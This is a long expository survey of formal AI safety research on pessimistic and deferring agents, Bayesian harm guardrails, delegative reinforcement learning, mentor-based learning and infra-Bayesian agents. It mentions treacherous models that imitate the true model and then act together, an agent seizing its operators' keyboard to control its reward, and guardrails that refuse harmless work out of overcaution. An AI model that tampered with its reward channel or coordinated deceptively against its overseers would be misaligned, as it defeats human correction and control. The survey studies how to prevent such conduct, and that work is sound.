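In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, raised a different possibility, that treacherous models might all copy the true one until it dropped out of the plausible set, and then act together. Cohen replied that this can't work if α is low enough. Models that make the same forecasts as the true one gain no weight relative to it, so they can't displace it by matching it. When they disagree with it, the agent is likely to ask, and a single answer can count against all of them.

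Vanessa Kosoy suggested a rule that asks less often. It applies when a mentor who never acts at random chooses between two actions. The designer assumes that harmful models have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ. The agent discards every model with a prior weight below δ, then adds up the prior weights of the remaining models that predict each action. It takes an action if that action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if no remaining model predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

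At first, a near-tie means the answer eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Later, each answer eliminates at least one model with a weight of δ or more. The total number of questions is therefore roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ, or about 17 when ε = 1 per cent and δ = 0.1 per cent.

Christiano accepted the calculation but thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The rule also assumes that asking is always safe, an assumption Kosoy said people should question. The agent also has to keep many models running, but Christiano expected efficient learning algorithms to run only one most of the time. Kosoy proposed training a population of neural networks from different starting points. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so the population might lack the model whose disagreement the agent needs.

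## When should one pessimistic model be enough to stop an action?

Even an agent that has the right dissenting model needs a rule for how much that model should count. The imitator only had to model its mentor, but an agent that seeks reward also needs models of the world, and one of them may forecast disaster from an action that scores well under all the others. If the agent averages their forecasts, a model with 2 per cent of the weight has 2 per cent of the influence. Several designs instead let one sufficiently plausible model block an action.

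### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case among its most probable world-models. The agent keeps its models in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their total weight exceeds a fixed share, β. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest expected discounted reward across the kept models, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

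Suppose the warehouse robot has four models and a β of 0.95. A parcel sent down the chute earns a reward of 1 if it arrives intact and almost nothing if it breaks. Taking the stairs is slower and earns less than 1.

| Model | Weight | Running total | Kept? | Value of chute | Value of stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.98 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
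| D | 0.02 | 1.00 | No | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all four models, the chute has a value of 0.79 and the stairs 0.48. In the worst case among the three models the robot keeps, the chute has a value of 0.1 and the stairs 0.4, so the robot takes the stairs. This choice depends on model C, which has 8 per cent of the weight. With a β of 0.85, the robot would keep only A and B and use the chute. With a β of 0.99, it would also keep D, and both actions would have a pessimistic value of zero.

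A robot that only planned for the worst case might stay on the stairs for ever, like the robot with the dogmatic prior. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor and a rule for deferral:

1. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights.
2. It calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both models were right.
3. It asks the mentor to act if that figure exceeds its own pessimistic value plus some positive random noise.
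4. It also asks whenever its pessimistic value is zero.

Suppose the robot is sure that the mentor would use the chute, and the noise is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The robot's pessimistic value is 0.4. If it draws model A, the mentor's figure is 0.9, so it asks the mentor when the noise is below 0.5, a 25 per cent chance. If it draws B, the chance is 20 per cent, and if it draws C or D it never asks. Overall, the chance that it asks is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 21 per cent. When the mentor sends a parcel down the chute and it arrives intact, C's weight falls from 8 per cent to 1 per cent. A and B now have 99 per cent between them, so C leaves the set and the robot starts using the chute by itself.

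### Matching the mentor and respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove three results about this agent. All three assume that the agent's world-models include the true environment, and the first two also assume that its models of the mentor include the mentor's true policy.

The agent's policy eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor's would from the same situation, and the probability of asking approaches zero. Neither result limits how long this takes, and the comparison doesn't count any reward the agent lost earlier. The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5, for an average of 0.75. For any value of β, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, whereas an imitator would keep flipping the coin.

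The third result is about events that have never happened, such as a robot crossing a yellow line on the warehouse floor. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent never causes such an event unless the mentor has already caused it. Designers don't have to define the event or even think of it. They only need an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognise the event, and a set of world-models that includes everything computable within a suitable limit.

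For any event E, the proof uses a copy of the true model that makes the same forecasts until E happens and then forecasts zero reward for ever. The argument has four steps:

1. Until E happens, the copy and the true model make identical forecasts, so Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their weights constant.
2. By Ville's inequality, the true model's weight will probably never fall far below its starting value, so the copy's weight won't either.
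3. The models outside the set have less than 1 − β of the weight between them. If the copy has more than that, it must be in the set.
4. Any policy that would cause E at the next step then has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent chooses a policy with a higher value if there is one, and asks the mentor if there isn't.

The chance that the agent ever breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the copy's prior weight. Suppose the true model starts with 1 per cent of the weight, and the copy is 20 bits longer because it also has to describe E. If each extra bit halves the weight, w is about one in 100 million. To guarantee at most a 1 per cent chance of breaking the precedent, the agent can ignore only the least probable ten-billionth of its posterior. Even if the agent first watched the mentor until the true model's weight was nearly 1, it could ignore only about a hundred-millionth.

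The dogmatic prior used the same kind of punishing model to keep an agent away from a useful action. The precedent theorem doesn't distinguish between these uses, because it protects harmless precedents as well as important ones. If no parcel has gone down the chute on a Sunday, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will wait for the mentor to send the first. Once the mentor crosses the yellow line and still receives a reward, that reward refutes the copy for that event, and the theorem no longer stops the robot from crossing. Crossing while someone is standing behind the line is a separate event with its own copy, but that copy has a longer description and so needs a higher β.

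The theorem covers only events that happen as soon as the agent acts. In a forum post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), the paper's first author explains how to apply it to delayed harm. The event can be defined as "the agent has taken an action that will probably kill everyone", which is true or false at the moment of acting, even if the deaths come later. But recognising such an event may take far more computation than recognising the deaths, so it may exceed the limit the designers set.

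### A committee of theorists

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* applies a similar idea to a guardrail, a separate check that can reject an agent's proposed actions. The paper describes a committee of wise people who each have a theory that fits the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose five members put the chance that an action causes harm at 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.6. A committee that accepts risks of up to 0.2 would approve the action if it used the average forecast, 0.13, but reject it if it used the highest. If the fifth member is right, the true risk is three times the limit.

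In practice, theories differ in plausibility, and a very large set will usually include one that predicts disaster. The guardrail therefore needs to drop implausible theories without dropping the true one. As with the imitator, Ville's inequality shows how low the threshold for dropping a theory has to be. The chance that the betting ratio against the true theory ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The theory's posterior weight is its prior weight divided by that ratio, so if it starts at 0.01, it has at least a 95 per cent chance of never falling below 0.0005. In general, it stays at or above δ times its prior weight with probability at least 1 − δ.

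The paper shows that this limit is nearly exact. Suppose there are only two theories, and a particular first observation has a probability of 5 per cent under the true theory and 100 per cent under its rival. After that, both theories make the same predictions forever. If the true theory starts with a weight of 0.01, there is a 5 per cent chance that its weight drops to 0.000505 and stays there.

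The guardrail can use the imitator's α rule to choose which theories to consult. With an α of 0.0004, the rule keeps every theory that has at least 0.04 per cent of the total weight, so it probably always keeps the true theory. The guardrail refuses an action if any kept theory puts the risk of harm above a limit C. With probability at least 95 per cent, every action it ever approves has a true risk of at most C. This holds even when the agent's own choices affect what it observes.

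If each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, a simpler rule works. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its forecast of harm and uses only the forecast from the theory with the highest product. With enough data, the true theory will have the largest weight. Another theory can then have a higher product only if it forecasts more harm, so the guardrail won't underestimate the risk. The theorem doesn't determine how much data is enough, and an agent that learns as it acts rarely gets independent observations.

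### The exploding slot machine

The paper tests these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden string of ten binary digits determines each arm's average payout. Each of the 1,024 possible strings is a theory, and all have the same prior weight. Individual payouts vary around the average. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so pursuing high payouts conflicts with safety. Otherwise the episode ends after 25 rounds or when the guardrail rejects every arm.

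Over 10,000 episodes, the experiment compared the two pessimistic rules with a guardrail that averaged all the theories' forecasts and a "cheating" guardrail that used the true theory. When the limit C was small, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions and the averaging guardrail allowed none. When C was 0.1, even the cheating guardrail allowed many, because C limits the risk of each action but not the total risk, and a 10 per cent risk in each of 25 rounds adds up to 93 per cent.

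With α near 1, the α rule rejected few arms, and the machine often exploded. With α near 0, it rejected almost all of them, so the agent was safe but earned very little, even with a generous C. With α in between, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes the reverse. The rule based on the highest product was about as cautious as the α rule with a low α.

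Guaranteeing with 95 per cent confidence that the true theory stays in the set would require an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and at values that low the guardrail blocks nearly everything. Larger values did better than the theorem guarantees, and the highest forecast usually matched or exceeded the true risk. But most of those successes came from fairly safe arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

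The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer pessimism to averaging, but its setup favoured averaging. Each hidden string came from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the averaged forecasts were correct on average by design. The main argument for pessimism is that a real agent's prior may give too little weight to the truth, and the experiment didn't test that case.

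### LawZero's averaged guardrail

Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero wants to use a system called Scientist AI to judge the actions of other AI systems and block harmful ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that uses a trained predictor to approximate the average over all theories, rather than searching for the worst plausible one. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

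This can still give an improbable theory a lot of influence when the background risk is low. Suppose most theories put the risk of harm at 0.1 per cent whether or not the system answers, but one theory, with a weight of 0.1 per cent, implies that answering is certain to cause harm. Answering then raises the average risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. That is an increase of 0.69 in the log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. If the background risk were 10 per cent, the same theory would raise the log-odds by only 0.01, and the system would answer. The worst-case rule with an α of 0.0004 would refuse in both cases.

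The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk, so designers must check the total separately. Their main theorem concerns another danger, that training might produce a predictor whose errors combine to hide a harmful plan. They measure safety by the ideal posterior rather than the true environment, so the theorem doesn't cover a hazard that the posterior misses.

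Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* points out that more computing power can bring such estimates closer to the exact posterior without any new data. That would reduce approximation errors, but it would not make a worst-case guardrail less cautious, because even the exact posterior includes theories that the data have not ruled out.

### What an absurd theory can block

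Both pessimistic rules need a threshold low enough to keep the true model, whose weight nobody knows. The same threshold keeps every false model that is equally probable. Suppose one theory has almost all the weight, and each extra bit of description halves a model's weight. If α is 0.0004, the guardrail also keeps a version of that theory with an added clause of up to 11 bits. Lowering α to one in a trillion allows a clause of up to 39 bits.

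Such a clause might be "the first parcel sent down the chute on a Sunday will start a fire." A million safe deliveries from Monday to Saturday would not count against this theory. A guardrail that keeps the theory must refuse every Sunday parcel, so it never observes the safe Sunday delivery that would refute the theory. The pessimistic agent may refuse too, but its mentor can send a parcel on a Sunday, and one safe delivery eliminates the theory. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* calls this overcaution an open problem and suggests adding a mentor.

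A bleak model can also stop the pessimistic agent from distinguishing good actions from bad ones. Suppose the robot keeps a model in which the chute and the stairs are both worth 0.05, while in every other model the chute is worth far more than the stairs. Both actions have a pessimistic value of 0.05, so the robot has no reason to prefer the chute. It will often ask the mentor, since the mentor's expected reward is usually much higher than 0.05, but it can't use the information in its other models.

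Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with a β of 99 per cent could still outperform a human mentor, because it would exploit patterns that people often miss even when their own observations make those patterns 99 per cent certain. But the precedent theorem required a β of 99.99999999 per cent in the example above, and far fewer useful patterns are that certain. In the forum post, michaelcohen accepts that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied there that an agent safe enough to rule out every catastrophe might always defer. Cohen and Hutter also mention earlier experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

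The pessimistic value can also be computed only for very simple sets of models. The forum post suggests approximating it with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. An adversary that searched badly would miss the models that matter, and nobody has shown that the guarantees would hold with this approximation.

### When no safe evidence can separate the models

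The case for letting one pessimistic model stop a harmful action is strongest when taking the action is the only way to learn which model is right. Cohen and Hutter give the example of an agent whose operators type in its rewards. In one of its models, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in another, it depends only on which keys are pressed. The two models make the same predictions as long as the operators control the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right, because it could gain a great deal if reward depends only on the keys. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would value this plan no higher than the first model does, and the first model predicts little reward because seizing the keyboard would not satisfy the operators. Cohen and Hutter present this argument informally.

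A guardrail has the same problem with its records of harm. One theory may predict whether harm has occurred, while another predicts whether a sensor has recorded it. They fit the data equally well until the sensor fails or someone tampers with it. If α is low enough, the guardrail will probably keep both theories until then. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt to tamper with the sensor without having seen an example.

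### If the truth has no prior weight

Neither guarantee applies if the true model has a prior weight of zero, because no positive threshold will then keep it in the set.

The posterior may also never settle. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only two biases, such as 0.4 and 0.6, equally likely at the start. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The agent is certain to swing infinitely often between being nearly sure of one bias and nearly sure of the other. Suppose heads means harm, α is 0.01 and the limit C is 0.45. While the guardrail keeps both theories, its highest forecast is 0.6, so it blocks the toss. Once tails are ahead by 12, it drops the 0.6 theory, puts the risk at 0.4 and allows a toss with a true risk of 0.5.

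Pessimism may still help if a model the agent has kept happens to predict at least as much harm as the action would really cause. For example, a robot with no model of a blocked chute will still refuse to use the chute if it keeps the damaged-chute model, which assigns breakage a probability of 0.9. But this is luck, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a model will exist or stay in the set.

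### Delegation with a limit on regret

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why an agent needs outside help to avoid traps. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, while taking action b once permanently traps the agent in a state with no reward. In a second environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe first move, so no algorithm can do well in both.

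If the agent gives each environment half the weight, a guardrail would refuse both actions and learn nothing. Cohen and Hutter's agent would find that both have a pessimistic value of zero and ask its mentor. Kosoy's agent also asks, but it decides this by considering what its advisor would do. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance, ε, of choosing an action that is optimal in the long run. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The advisor would never choose b in the first environment or a in the second, so once the advisor chooses a, the agent can rule out the second environment and continue alone.

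In the full algorithm, the agent uses Thompson sampling, drawing a new hypothesis to follow at the start of each interval. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers. If even one of them implies that the advisor would never take the action, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent lets the advisor choose. The agent permanently discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold. This limits how long a false hypothesis can block an action, but it creates a small risk of discarding the true one.

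Kosoy proves a limit on regret, the difference between the agent's expected reward and that of the best possible policy. The proof requires a finite number of hypotheses, N, one of which must be true. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) / h]^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions, t measures the cost of mistakes that the agent can recover from, C is an unspecified constant, and h is the agent's horizon, roughly how many steps ahead it cares about. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on regret falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows about tenfold. The agent therefore delegates a shrinking share of its decisions.

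The bound is informative only for very long horizons. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an ε of 0.1, the horizon must exceed about 28 million steps for the bound to fall below 1, even if C is 1 and t is 0. With a hundred hypotheses, the horizon must exceed 55 trillion steps. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but its settings depend on the horizon, so the designer must choose the horizon in advance.

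Cohen and Hutter's results allow infinitely many models, assume much less about the mentor and compare the agent only with that mentor. Kosoy's agent must come close to the best possible policy, even if its advisor picks at random among safe actions and usually gets little reward. But the advisor must never make a fatal choice. If the advisor chose b even once in the first environment, the agent would be stuck in the trap permanently.

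## Can an agent act safely when none of its models is true?

Kosoy's agent and the pessimistic ones need a true model in their set. An agent smaller than its world can't hold a complete model of it, so a designer may have to assume that every model is false. The posterior will usually settle on whichever model forecasts best, but that model can give no useful warning of a disaster even if it predicts ordinary days very well.

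### The closest false model

The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q), or relative entropy, measures how far a model q is from the true probabilities p. It is the model's average extra loss per observation, in nats, compared with a forecaster who knows p. If the observations are independent draws from p, each one raises the log odds of the closer of two models by, on average, the difference between their relative entropies. The posterior therefore concentrates on the models with the lowest relative entropy, as Robert Berk proved in 1966 under mild conditions.

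Suppose a warehouse robot has two models of a chute that breaks some parcels and very occasionally starts a fire.

| Outcome | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.899 | 0.899999 | 0.799 |
| Broken | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fire | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Relative entropy | 0 | 0.0059 | 0.0367 |

Model A has the correct breakage rate but underestimates fires a thousandfold. Model B has the correct fire rate but predicts twice as many breakages as there are. A is closer to the truth because breakages are far more common. If the two start with equal weight, A will typically be ahead by about 20 trillion to one after 1,000 parcels. Each fire multiplies B's odds by 1,000, but the 999 or so ordinary parcels between fires typically multiply A's odds by about 20 quadrillion.

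If a fire costs $100,000 and the chute saves a dollar per parcel, the robot keeps using the chute because it expects fires to cost an average of 10 cents per parcel, when they really cost $100. Choosing by the worst plausible model helps only briefly, because a guardrail with an α of 0.0004 would drop model B after about 200 ordinary parcels. A ratio test against a rival predictor that allows for fires would probably raise the alarm at the first fire, too late to prevent it.

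### Similarity instead of a prior

Plaut and colleagues do not use a prior over worlds. Their agent has a mentor and a way to tell how similar two situations are. At each step, it sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes this probability, because in real life people find out only whether a catastrophe happened.

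The assumption that replaces a true world-model is called local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in this one. Suppose L is 0.01 per kilogram and the mentor sent a 3 kg parcel down the chute. Sending a 3.2 kg parcel the same way then raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.002, compared with what the mentor would do with that parcel.

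Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe minus the agent's chance:

regret = Π μ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Π μ(xₜ, aₜ)

where Π means the product over all the steps. If the mentor would get through with probability 0.99 and the agent gets through with probability 0.97, the regret is 0.02.

Local generalization alone is not enough. Suppose situations are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other has a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. This satisfies the assumption with L = 1, but knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict the safe action in the next. Over a million steps, an agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections.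 In the rest it has to guess. About half its guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension, d, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. If the mentor uses the chute for parcels below a weight limit, and the limit is one of 16 known values, d is 4, because a good learner halves the possibilities with every mistake. If the limit could be any number, an adversary could force mistakes forever. A second version of the theorem covers classes like this, provided the situations don't cluster too tightly.

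### The algorithm and its bounds

The designer fixes the number of steps, T, in advance. With two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent lists a finite number of policies that together approximate the whole class, and gives them equal weight.
2. At each step, with a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor however familiar the situation is. It then reduces the weight of the policies that would have acted differently.
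3. If it didn't ask, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and notes the action that policy recommends.
4. It searches its records for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action. If even that one is farther away than a set distance, the agent asks the mentor and records the answer.
5. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each. If the agent makes at most 50 mistakes and none adds more than 0.0001 to the risk, together they add at most 0.005. The algorithm uses a shorter distance for longer runs, so the total risk, not just the average, can fall as T grows.

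Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected regret and the expected number of questions are at most

regret: d · L · T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions: (d + Wⁿ) · T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation and W is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets. The regret approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks. With one measurement, a run eight times as long halves the bound on regret, and one 64 times as long halves the bound on the share of questions. With ten measurements, the run must be two million times as long to halve the first and about four trillion times as long to halve the second.

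Because the agent never observes the risks, its behaviour doesn't depend on them. The bounds therefore hold for every kind of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including ones the designer never thought of. They compare the agent only with its mentor, so low regret doesn't show that the agent is safe if the mentor is reckless.

### Actions that can't be undone

The first algorithm compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't penalize an action that does no immediate harm but leads to a worse situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. For example, the first action might lead either to a state with a reward of 1 at every step or to a state with no reward. If the mentor would reach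 the first state and the agent reaches the second, the agent's regret grows by 1 at every later step. Cohen and Hutter's comparison would count that agent as a success because it starts from wherever the agent has ended up.

The proof reuses the earlier kind of guarantee by treating any departure from where the mentor's action would have led as a catastrophe. If the total chance of a departure is at most r, the agent loses at most about r · T from being in worse states, plus at most r from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. Regret therefore grows more slowly than T if the algorithm makes r shrink as T grows.

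The new algorithm again acts alone only in familiar situations. Its regret and its number of questions both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

so the average regret per step and the share of questions both approach zero. The world may have infinitely many states, some of which the agent can never leave, and nobody resets the agent. With one measurement, the bounds on both averages halve each time T becomes 16 times as large. With ten measurements, T must become about four million times as large. Unlike Kosoy's delegating agent, this one needs no hypotheses about the world, but it is guaranteed only to approach its mentor.

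### When similar situations are not similar

Local generalization requires a measure of distance that reflects risk. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps for spots larger than 3 mm, a measure based on size alone treats two very different cases as nearly the same. They answer that a better description of the X-rays would place the two spots far apart. But whoever builds that description has to know about the jump or learn about it safely.

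A missing measurement is worse than a badly scaled one. If the chute jams only when parcels follow each other too closely, and the robot's description of a situation leaves out the time since the last parcel, a dangerous situation and a safe one can be at distance zero, and then no value of L makes the assumption true. The robot will treat the dangerous situation as familiar and won't ask.

The agent needs to know the distance to the nearest recorded case, but it doesn't need to know L or have an explicit description of each situation. The theorems assume that it calculates this distance perfectly, but reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem. The agent must also observe everything relevant about its situation.

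The algorithm also still partly assumes realizability, because the mentor's policy must be in the known class. For example, if a mentor stops using the chute when they smell smoke, a robot that can't detect smoke has no policy that matches the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because listing the policies takes too much computation.

### Hypotheses with gaps

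Kosoy and Alexander Appel take a different approach, called infra-Bayesianism. They keep hypotheses about the world but let each one leave parts of it undescribed. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles. The people around it are harder to predict, and they may react to what it did earlier, so a hypothesis gives only a set of possible probabilities for their behaviour.

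A hypothesis M maps each action a to a set M(a) of probability distributions over what the agent will observe. The action's value under M is the lowest expected reward across the distributions in that set. The agent therefore assumes the worst about whatever M leaves unspecified, whereas the pessimistic agents chose the worst of several complete models.

M counts as true if the real probabilities lie within M(a) at every step. These probabilities may change from one step to the next, even in response to the agent. This condition replaces realizability. For example, the model "the chute breaks between 20 and 80 per cent of parcels" is true if the chance of breakage is 0.3 today and 0.7 tomorrow, while a model with a fixed chance of 0.5 is false on both days.

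Suppose an agent that holds this hypothesis can buy two kinds of ticket on the next parcel for $4 each. One pays $10 if the parcel breaks, and the other pays $10 if it arrives intact. A Bayesian agent spreads its prior for the chance of breakage evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, so it puts that chance at 0.5.

| Purchase | Expected gain, single prior | Lowest expected gain, set of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
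| Breakage ticket | $1 | −$2 |
| Intact ticket | $1 | −$2 |
| Both tickets | $2 | $2 |

If someone offers only one of the tickets, the Bayesian agent buys it and the other agent refuses. If someone offers the pair, both agents buy it, because the pair costs $8 and always pays $10. No single prior could lead an agent to refuse each ticket when it is offered alone. The two tickets' expected payments must add up to $10, so at least one is worth $5 or more.

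Refusing protects the agent from a seller who knows more than it does, but it loses money when the odds really are even. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that she doesn't average over the set, though that would be simpler, because averaging brings back a single prior. A single prior's guarantees cover only environments that match something in it.

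### What infra-Bayesian agents can guarantee

Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the worst-case reward under a true hypothesis. If their algorithm has low regret on every hypothesis in its class, its average reward will eventually be close to or above the highest worst-case reward under any true hypothesis.

Its forecasts come from an imaginary betting market, an idea related to the gambler in the ratio test. Each hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions and has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts lie outside that set. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its forecasts to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning, and the forecasts have to move towards the sets allowed by the true hypotheses. The error at each step, relative to a given hypothesis, is the squared Hellinger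 distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution that hypothesis allows. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 99 per cent chance that the total error relative to a true one stays below 12.2, however long the run.

Kosoy had already proved regret bounds for a simpler setting, repeated choices with no changing state, in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). The 2025 paper tightens those bounds and adds one for tasks made up of repeated episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with rewards scaled so that an episode is worth about 1 at most, regret over T episodes is at most

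H · √(S³ · A · T)

where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With five steps, ten states and two actions, the average regret per episode falls below 0.1 after about five million episodes. Nobody has found an efficient way to run the algorithm.

These theorems assume that what a true hypothesis guarantees is available again in every round, whatever the agent did before. An agent in a permanent trap no longer has that guarantee, so the bounds don't protect against a first fatal mistake. The bounds are also not useful if the only true hypothesis is "anything may happen", which is always true but guarantees nothing and gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. The designer still has to find hypotheses that are both true and informative, which should be easier than finding a complete model but may not be easy.

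### Learning without losing the worst case

An agent can make poor choices if, after an observation, it only updates each distribution in its set by Bayes' rule and then takes the worst case. An infra-Bayesian agent also tracks the reward it would have expected if it had observed something else.

Suppose the set contains two distributions, and the agent sees an event that has a probability of 0.5 under the first and 0.01 under the second. Without the event, it would have earned a reward of 1. Let u and v be the rewards that the two distributions now predict, each between 0 and 1. The agent compares 0.5u + 0.5 with 0.01v + 0.99 and plans for the distribution with the lower value. The first is lower whenever u is below 0.98, so the agent usually plans for the distribution that made the event more likely. If it dropped the constants, it would compare 0.5u with 0.01v and would usually plan for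 the distribution that made the event less likely. Keeping the constants ensures that an observation never gives the agent a reason to abandon the plan it made beforehand.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working learner of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). In their main test, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms that paid 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7. In risky worlds, the better-looking arm also occasionally paid −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to whether the world was risky and planned for the worse case.

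When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4 per cent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did equally well, but one that thought only 1 per cent of worlds were risky had a rate of 65 per cent. Thompson sampling hardly helped. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times. The median regret of a Bayesian agent with the correct prior was 0.4.

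This test shows that the method can protect an agent from a badly weighted prior, though the protection has a large downside when the danger is rare. Both agents' hypotheses included the true world, so the test doesn't cover agents whose models are all false.

### Probability that a universal prior leaves unassigned

Universal agents have gaps in their forecasts for a different reason. A universal prior includes programs that stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The probabilities such a program assigns to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Researchers have usually treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that it could equally well represent ignorance about what comes next. The forecast then becomes a set of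 distributions, one for each way of dividing up the missing probability, and the agent can value each plan under whichever distribution is worst for it.

The interpretation of missing probability can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1 and action 2 always gives a reward of 2, but half the probability goes missing each time the agent takes action 2. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is therefore worth 1. If missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, since that is the lowest reward in the example. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should choose action 2.

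Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations agree when rewards can't be negative and a reward of zero is possible, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does. They also prove that an optimal policy exists for a wide range of goals, provided events in the very distant future matter little enough. With worst-case valuation, a program can approximate a plan's value from below under suitable conditions, which isn't always possible if missing probability means death. These results don't limit the agent's losses in a world that its programs fail to describe.

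They don't think ignorance by itself justifies planning for the worst. An agent could instead ignore the programs that have stopped and rescale the remaining forecasts so they add up to 1, as Solomonoff proposed. In the example, always taking action 2 would then be worth 2, three times its value if the agent treats the missing probability as its chance of death.

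## Can a wrong prior remove an agent's reason to defer?

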